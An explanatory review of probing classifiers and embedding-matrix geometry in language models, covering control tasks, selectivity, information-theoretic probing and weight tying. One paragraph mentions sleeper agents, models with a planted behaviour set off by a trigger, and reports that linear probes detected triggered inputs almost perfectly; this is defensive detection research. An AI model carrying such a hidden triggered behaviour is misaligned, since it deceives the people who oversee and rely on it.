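# What probing classifiers and embedding matrices can and cannot show about language models

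## What are probes and embedding matrices, and what are they taken to show?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Some older models, such as BERT, instead fill in a hidden word in the middle of a sentence, but their parts are much the same. Between input and output, the network works only with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. These numbers get their values from training, and no programmer decides what they stand for. Researchers therefore have to work out from the vectors what information a model holds about a text, and they usually do this in one of two ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The other is to study the geometry of the embedding matrix, the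 table that holds one vector for each entry in the model's vocabulary.

### From token to prediction

A program called a tokenizer cuts a phrase such as "a morning run" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, according to Guha's *Representational Capacity* (2026). Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, the two open models in Papadimitriou and Prince's *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (2025), share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens. About 28,000 of these are whole words or the beginnings of words, and the rest are fragments.

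The token's number selects one row of the embedding matrix $E$, which has $V$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ ranges from 768 to 8,192 in the models Guha considers. The lookup can be written as $x_i = E^\top e_i$, where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication just copies row $i$. The row is a static embedding, so "run" gets the same one in "a morning run" as in "they run".

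Context comes in afterwards. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, write one layer's update like this, leaving out the normalisation steps:

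$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding row, $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention step, and $h_\ell$ is the token's representation at layer $\ell$. Every layer adds to the total, so the embedding row remains one term of the sum at every depth. But by the middle layers, the two uses of "run" have different representations because different neighbouring tokens have contributed to them.

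After the last layer $L$ comes the unembedding matrix, which again has one vector $u_j$ for each token. The model multiplies $u_j$ and the final representation component by component and adds up the products. This dot product is token $j$'s score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = j) = \frac{\exp(u_j \cdot h_L)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k \cdot h_L)}$$

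Some models use the same table for input and output, which is called weight tying. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their tables, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two. The Qwen3 family ties them in models up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. Lopardo and colleagues also compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one, after fitting the best linear map between the tables. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the tied vectors scored 0.719 against the untied model's output table and 0.525 against its input table. At least in this model, the tied "embedding matrix" is mostly an unembedding matrix, which matters to anyone who analyses it.

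### A probing experiment step by step

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets out its parts formally. An experiment goes as follows.

1. Take a trained model $f$, which maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$, run text through the model and save the representations $f_\ell(x)$.
3. Obtain a probing dataset, in which each input $x$ has a label $z$ for the property of interest.
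4. Train a probe $g$ to predict $z$ from $f_\ell(x)$.
5. Score the probe on examples that were not in its training data.

Belinkov writes the score as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the model's training data and $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the probing dataset. The notation is clumsy, but it shows that the score depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model.

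For example, suppose the representations have three components and the vector for "run" in "a morning run" is $h = (1, -0.5, 2)$. A linear softmax probe for noun against verb has one row of weights for each class. Suppose the trained weights are $(0.8, -0.4, 0.3)$ for noun and $(-0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$ for verb, with no constant terms. The noun score is $0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.6$ and the verb score is $-0.2 - 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.3$. The softmax of these is about 0.79 for noun and 0.21 for verb, so the probe correctly labels the word a noun. Only the noun row minus the verb row, $(1, -1, -0.1)$, affects the answer. The probe outputs "noun" whenever the dot product of $h$ with this difference vector is positive, so it divides the space in two with a plane. The difference vector is perpendicular to that plane and is called the probe's direction.

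In general, a linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. A multi-layer probe, or MLP probe, adds at least one nonlinear layer between $h$ and the softmax, which lets it draw curved or broken boundaries. For example, if a property held exactly when one of the first two components of $h$ was positive and the other negative, no plane would separate the cases, but a small MLP probe could. Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom a probe should have.

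A probe can be a regression instead of a classifier when the property comes in degrees. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for also working in reverse, with an "encoding probe" that predicts the representation from the property. The logit lens is a closely related method that requires no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a representation from a middle layer, which gives a set of scores for the next token.

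### Ways of reading an embedding matrix

The embedding matrix requires no input text and no labels. An analyst can load the table and start measuring, usually with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In current models, most pairs of tokens have a cosine close to 0. *LLaCO* (2026) reports figures for the input tables of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mean cosine over pairs of tokens was between 0.016 and 0.030, and the average token's nearest neighbour had a cosine of 0.23 to 0.49. A nearest neighbour at 0.4 is far closer than chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 components typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, and the closest of 100,000 random vectors would reach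 only about 0.07.

A token's nearest neighbours are often variants of the same word. Guha examined dozens of open models and found many clusters such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". He also found a group of models, nearly all with tied tables, whose mean cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same cosine can be unusual in one model and ordinary in another.

A more ambitious technique is vector arithmetic. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper that introduced the word2vec method, wanted the word that stands to "small" as "biggest" stands to "big". They computed

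$$X = x_{\text{biggest}} - x_{\text{big}} + x_{\text{small}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with $X$, leaving the three words of the question out of the search. The hoped-for answer is "smallest".

Analysts also run clustering algorithms, which sort the rows into groups of near neighbours. To plot the table, they project it onto a few axes, usually chosen by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They also compare the table's distances with an outside standard. Papadimitriou and Prince correlated distances between Pythia's input vectors with human ratings of word pairs. The correlation was 0.56 for pairs rated on similarity ("car" and "truck") and 0.21 for pairs rated on relatedness ("car" and "road").

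### What early studies concluded

The conclusions in this part date from 2013 to 2018 and concern networks that are tiny by current standards, but they set the expectations that later critics challenged.

Word2vec trains a shallow network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth had argued in the 1950s that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which gave reason to expect that this training would capture meaning (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions to test word vectors, and their best vectors produced exactly the right word for 65.6% of them. Given copper and Cu, one set of vectors correctly produced Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but produced plutonium for uranium. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words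 and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), concluded that simple operations on word vectors yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding".

This arithmetic has worked less reliably on the embedding matrices of large models. When Guha computed king − man + woman, "queen" was only somewhere in the top 40, even after he had removed every token containing "king", "woman" or "women". *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that word2vec and GloVe, another method for static embeddings, often beat open-source large models on analogies. Large models may still encode these relationships, but mixed with other information. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) recovers the king and queen analogy in Llama-2-7b's representations after isolating a smaller subspace that carries word meaning.

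The first classifiers called probes were used on image models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block, and it almost never rose along the way. Alain and Bengio concluded that deeper layers make the classes easier to separate with a plane.

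At about the same time, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained probes to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector. They assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. Using vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input, probes predicted length with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer. They were surprised that a plain average of word2vec vectors gave 45% to 65%. This was possible because the components of word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more words produces a shorter vector, and a probe can infer the number of words from the vector's length.

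Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, extended the method to ten tasks and stated explicitly that if a classifier can predict the tense of the main verb, the encoder "is storing readable tense information". Their results cast doubt on the idea that such information comes from training the encoder. A recurrent encoder trained to translate English into French scored 89.5% on tense, while the same architecture with random weights, using pretrained word vectors, scored 89.2%. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and the word vectors already encode it.

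### Three meanings of "encode"

"The model encodes X" can make three different claims, and much of the argument about both methods comes from sliding between them.

The claim that a model represents X can mean that X is decodable. X is decodable if some specified kind of probe predicts it from the representation better than a suitable baseline does. Decodability alone is a weak claim, because the raw text contains nearly everything anyone might want to predict, and a strong enough probe could recover much of it from the earliest layer.

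Saying that a representation contains X can mean that X is easy to decode, so that a linear probe or a handful of labelled examples is enough. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it easily with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone standing in front of the lion. In their ResNet, the probes' error kept falling with depth. No layer can add information about the label that its input lacked, so the label must have become easier to decode.

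It can also mean that the model uses X, so that removing or altering X inside the model changes the output as expected. For instance, changing the encoded number of a subject from singular to plural should make "are" more likely than "is". No probe score can establish this because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the score doesn't take the model's own task into account. A probe can easily decode a property that the model doesn't use, and a linear probe can miss one that the model uses in a different form. Similarly, the embedding matrix shows that "cat" and "cats" are close together, but not whether any later layer relies on that closeness.

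Barez and colleagues still count probes "among the most widely used tools" for analysing representations. They approve of using probes to establish that information is present, compare layers, audit a model for sensitive information and suggest hypotheses for causal tests. They don't accept a probe as proof that a model uses a property, or a low score as proof that the property is absent. Their favourable example is a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used probes as an alarm for "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted behaviour that a trigger sets off. An alarm of this kind only requires the difference between triggered and normal inputs to be decodable, and simple linear probes told them apart almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%.

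The inferences that critics dispute go further:

- A high score shows that the model learned the property, when the probe may have learned it from its own labelled data (control tasks, which use random labels, test for this).
- A low score shows that the property is missing, when a stronger probe might have found it.
- The probe reads the property it is named after, when it may be reading something correlated with it, such as word frequency.
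- A decodable property must have been necessary for the model's training task.
- A decodable property is one that the model uses, which amnesic probing checks by removing the property and watching the output.
- A change in behaviour after such a removal is due to that property alone, when the edit may have damaged others.
- The probe's direction is the direction that the model itself computes with.
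- A high cosine between two rows of an embedding matrix has a fixed meaning, when a different table might give the same predictions.
- Neighbours in the table are neighbours in meaning, when spelling or frequency may have put them there.

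## Did the probe read the property from the model or learn it by itself?

A strong enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much a probe's score reflects the model. Hewitt's blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the model to a camera. Anyone can train a neural network to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images.

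Part-of-speech tagging is especially prone to this problem. Most words have the same part of speech nearly every time they occur, and a word's identity is usually easy to recover from its representation. So a probe can identify the word "the" and learn from its training labels that it is a determiner, whether or not the model groups determiners together. Hewitt's post gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and the model's representation doesn't distinguish R from S. A probe ought to confuse the two. But if the representation also contains the word's identity, the probe can learn from its labels which words are R and which are S, and it no longer confuses them.

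### Untrained networks as a baseline

An early check was to run the same probe on an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time, with its weights left at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict 45 part-of-speech tags. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. For comparison, they also scored a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

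| Share of probe's training data | Untrained LSTM | Best trained language model | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

A probe trained on all the labels scored only about three points higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. With 1% of the labels, the gap was twenty points, and the probe on the untrained network scored below the look-up rule.

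Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a random recurrent network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe with plenty of labels can work out which words are nearby and memorise which combinations go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from a single representation. Probes on untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained one. Probes on the trained networks were still better at tagging, so memorised word combinations can't explain that advantage.

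In the published comparisons, untrained transformers are a much weaker baseline. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports considerably lower accuracy on an untrained BERT than on the trained one. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) got 94.0% on part of speech from the smallest GPT-2 with a multi-layer probe, and 47.9% from the same architecture with random weights. They gave each probe only one pass through its data, which may account for some of the difference from the LSTM results. Whatever the cause, beating random weights is harder in some experiments than in others.

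If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, training contributed something, but the comparison doesn't show what. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, point out that the two networks differ in more than the property of interest. The trained model may just hold a summary of the surrounding words that is easier for the probe to use. The baseline also doesn't directly measure how much the probe could do by itself.

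### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang kept the model the same and changed the labels. A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of possible answers as the real task, but each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one random label, which it keeps in every context.

For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a label $C(v)$ for each word type $v$ from the 45 tags, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the corpus. The control label of the $i$-th word in a sentence is then just

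$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

No model can have learned these labels in training, because they were drawn afterwards. The probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It has to guess the label of any word that wasn't in the probe's training data, so its highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in that data, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

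Dependency edges need a different control task. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "barked". The probe has to predict the position of each word's head. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position for each word type might not exist in a shorter sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. If "dog" is assigned the last rule, every "dog" in the corpus attaches to the final word of its sentence.

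Control-task selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Here is a made-up example with six word types, two tags and eight test occurrences. Every test word also appeared in the probe's training data.

| Word | Real tags in the test set | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| run | noun, verb | noun |
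| walk | noun, verb | verb |
| cat | noun | noun |
| sea | noun | verb |
| eat | verb | verb |
| sit | verb | noun |

If the representation contains only the word's identity, the probe can get all eight control labels right. On the real task, it must give "run" the same answer both times, and likewise "walk", so it gets six out of eight. Selectivity is 75 − 100 = −25 points. If the representation contains only "noun" or "verb", the probe gets every real tag right. On the control task, half of the nouns and half of the verbs have the label "noun" and the rest have "verb", so the probe gets at most four out of eight. Selectivity is 100 − 50 = 50 points.

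Finally, suppose the representation contains both and the probe is flexible enough to use either. It scores 100% on both tasks, so selectivity is zero. The representation does contain the part of speech, but the scores don't show whether the probe used it or memorised labels for many words.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo in their experiments, a 2018 predecessor of BERT that combines two LSTM language models processing text in opposite directions. They trained probes on its first layer with the Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences.

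| Part-of-speech probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
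| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The two probes have nearly identical accuracies on the real task but not on the control task. The probe with 1,000 hidden units gets 92.8% on the control task, which is surprisingly high for 45 arbitrary labels. With ELMo's 1,024-component vectors as input, it has about a million weights, plenty to memorise a label for each word in the vocabulary. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and still gets 71.2%, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

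Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered real accuracy by a tenth of a point and almost quadrupled selectivity. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also worked at the right strength, though that strength was hard to find. Training on fewer sentences worked too, at least for part of speech, because a general pattern takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairings, but it greatly reduced real accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. In the table, it slightly lowers the selectivity of both multi-layer probes.

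Restricting the probe's training data can also backfire. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's sixth layer with its static embeddings, which contain no context, on two dependency tasks. The static embeddings scored higher with up to 1,024 training examples on one task and 512 on the other. They suspect that a probe with little data first learns easy clues from individual words, such as the relation between "the" and its noun. If so, a small training set can favour the memorisation it was meant to prevent.

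For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix. At default settings it had 89.0% accuracy on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer had 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang's text gives the bilinear probe's default selectivity as 16.7, but their table lists that number for the bilinear probe with dropout. The simpler probe's advantage at default settings is therefore about 7 points, not 17. Dropout also increased the bilinear probe's selectivity more than the weight decay they eventually chose. Because the multi-layer probes were clearly more accurate on this task, Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some information about syntax, and that one might reasonably choose the less selective probe.

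They also compared the two probes' mistakes. The multi-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined two separate signals, the plural ending and the proper name, to create its own distinction. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that a more accurate probe misleads less often overall. The probes' total accuracies were 97.2% and 97.3%, too close for this example to settle the disagreement.

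### When accuracy and selectivity disagree about layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which looks like evidence that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added an untrained LSTM that runs on ELMo's own trained word vectors. These are the linear probe's scores, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

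| Representation | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher for layer 1, while selectivity is 5.4 points higher for layer 2. Hewitt and Liang propose that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a clue to the part of speech. This would explain why accuracy is higher for layer 1 even if that layer doesn't represent grammar better. In the post, Hewitt writes that the result is consistent with this explanation but "merely reopens the question".

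That caution seems right. Layer 2 has the higher selectivity only because its control accuracy is six points lower, and its accuracy on the real task is lower too. A layer can gain selectivity simply by encoding less information about word identity, so ranking layers by selectivity doesn't show which ones represent parts of speech best.

A multi-layer probe scored 97.1% on an untrained LSTM and 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether layer 2 learned anything about parts of speech. But selectivity was 8.8 on layer 2 and 1.6 on the untrained network. Probes on layer 2 have less access to word identity but are about as accurate, which suggests that they use other information.

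### What high selectivity leaves open

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself, which is true of the labels, but the representation affects how hard those labels are to memorise. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, a multi-layer probe scored 69.6% on a part-of-speech control task with the trained model and 45.7% with random weights. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but this result better fits Hewitt and Liang's comparison to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Li and colleagues also tested a method with no separate probe, which puts trainable vectors in front of the text and lets the model output the tag. The two standard checks ranked the three methods in opposite orders. By selectivity, the method without a probe was the worst, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the multi-layer probe and 40.8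 for the linear one. By the untrained-network baseline it was the best, since with random weights it did barely better than always guessing the same tag.

A larger gap is that the control task measures only the memorisation of word types. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a small probe on BERT's third layer could identify the next word 62.3% of the time, compared with about 12% from the static embeddings. The previous word could be identified from layer 2 51.2% of the time. A probe could work out the previous word and label anything after "the" or "a" as a noun. This would help on the real task but not on the control task, where labels don't depend on context. Selectivity would rise even though the probe had worked out "noun" by itself from neighbouring words. Probing datasets contain other shortcuts, and a control based on word types doesn't detect most of them.

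High selectivity is evidence against one rival explanation, that the probe has memorised a label for each word. Barez and colleagues claim more than the method can show when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

A researcher can build a control for a different shortcut if they know what it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which representations from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between representations and labels. The real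 probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

Shuffling every label independently is a much weaker test, though it has a similar name. The shuffled labels have no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal would score at chance on those examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b, scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task with real labels and about 0.33 with shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang's labels are random but consistent, so a probe can learn them and its score is informative.

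### What low selectivity leaves open

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words. They also note that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is a look-up table with no learned parameters. A low selectivity score therefore means that the look-up is easy, and is weak evidence of whether the property is present. In the made-up case above, the score was zero even though the property was present.

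Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflection (whether "walked" is past tense, for example) and lexeme ("walk" as the base form of "walked"). As with ELMo, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones. In English, linear accuracy on inflection stayed around 0.9 to 1.0, and selectivity across models and languages was 0.4 to 0.6. Lexeme accuracy began at 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations mostly drive the early lexeme scores. They may be right, but selectivity would almost certainly have been near zero even if the models represented lexemes perfectly. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can learn the real task as a look-up from word types, just as it learns the control task.

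Selectivity can be negative even while a model is learning the property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B across 19 training checkpoints. For two properties, the distance between a word and its head and the word's depth in the dependency tree, selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint, because these properties depend on context and are harder to decode than the word's identity. Selectivity still rose steadily, and since the control scores hardly changed during training, the rise came from better scores on the real task.

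If the worry is that a probe has memorised words, a more direct remedy is to test it only on words that were not in its training data, since it can't have memorised the answers for those. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes of how models count the characters in a word, and argues that control tasks don't suit such a setting. The same split also makes Hewitt and Liang's subtraction pointless. When Wang and colleagues probed for the frequency of words and word sequences, they kept the training and test sequences separate, so the control probes did worse than guessing the average every time, and all their scores were negative. Subtracting a negative score then gave a selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

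## Should a probe be as simple or as strong as possible?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour small probes, because they have less room to memorise labels. Pimentel and colleagues instead use information theory to argue that a researcher should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex it is. But their argument also implies that a perfect probe's score would describe only the language in the dataset, not the model. Most later proposals try to avoid this problem by measuring how easy a property is to extract.

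### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Let $T$ be a word's label, such as its part of speech, and $R$ its representation. The entropy of $T$ is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to state the label:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Four equally common tags have an entropy of 2 bits, and the figure falls if some tags are more common than others. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The difference is the mutual information:

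$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing is an attempt to estimate this quantity. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each label given each representation. A probe supplies an approximation, $q(t \mid r)$. Its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over examples, is the loss that researchers usually train probes to minimise. It has two parts:

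$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So the cross-entropy can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of representation. Words with one kind are nouns 90% of the time, and words with the other kind are verbs 90% of the time. Then $H(T)$ is 1 bit, $H(T \mid R)$ is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that picks the likelier tag but gives it a probability of only 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so its estimate is 0.36 bits. A probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.9 reaches the full 0.53 bits. Both probes are 90% accurate, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference.

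The probe that does best on held-out text therefore gives the tightest bound. A large probe that only memorised its training labels would do badly on new words, so it would not tighten the bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false choice when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task. A probe learns the task by approximating $p(t \mid r)$, and it cannot do better than the representation allows.

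In reply, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Some researchers think the choice between a simple and a strong probe matters because a low cross-entropy can come from either an informative representation or a probe that fits unusually well. The algebra on both sides of this debate is correct. For a single representation, a better fit only improves the estimate of how much information it contains. But when two representations are compared, the one with the lower cross-entropy may contain more information, or its probe may just have been easier to train.

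### Why a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing a variable $X$ cannot add information about another variable $T$. For any function $f$, $I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$. A language model computes its representations only from the sentence $S$, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does.

They may not contain less, either. Suppose that no two sentences have the same representations. Then some function $f^{-1}$ maps the representations $R$ of a whole sentence back to the sentence, and the theorem applies a second time:

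$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T; f^{-1}(R)) = I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's representations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does. The same would be true of an untrained network with the one-to-one property. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that it would also be true of a list that gives each sentence its own serial number.

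Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the mapping from sentences to vectors is one-to-one, because two sentences would almost never land on exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-style models. With random starting weights and any finite number of training steps, the probability that two different prompts have the same last-token representation is zero. They also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 family, and found no match. The result applies only to real prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's components are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors.

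Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This holds only for information in the text up to and including the token being probed. In a decoder-only model, the representation of "love" in "love is blind" cannot include the words that follow, so a probe may lack the context needed to distinguish a noun from a verb.

The information can also take a lot of computation to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from GPT-2's representations by running candidate tokens through the model until one matched, which is unlike anything an ordinary probe does. Recovering a 20-token prompt took 28 seconds on average with a guided search, and more than an hour when they tried tokens in random order.

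### Control functions and gain

To put a probe's result in context, Pimentel and colleagues replaced Hewitt and Liang's control task with a control function $c$, which removes something from the representation and leaves the labels alone. In their experiments, $c$ identifies the word and looks up a static embedding for it, which discards the context. The gain is the information that this step loses:

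$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In practice, they trained one set of probes on multilingual BERT and another on fastText, a method for static embeddings. For each estimate, they tried 50 multi-layer probes and kept the one that performed best on validation data. The table gives some of their results in bits and also shows the gain as a share of $H(T)$.

| Task | $H(T)$ | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain |
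|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. On dependency labels, which name a word's relation to its head, such as subject or object, it beat fastText in all eleven. The largest gain was 12%, in English, and the gain was below 5% in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

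These percentages understate BERT's advantage over fastText, a static embedding, because they are shares of the label's whole entropy, most of which the word alone already removes. On English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

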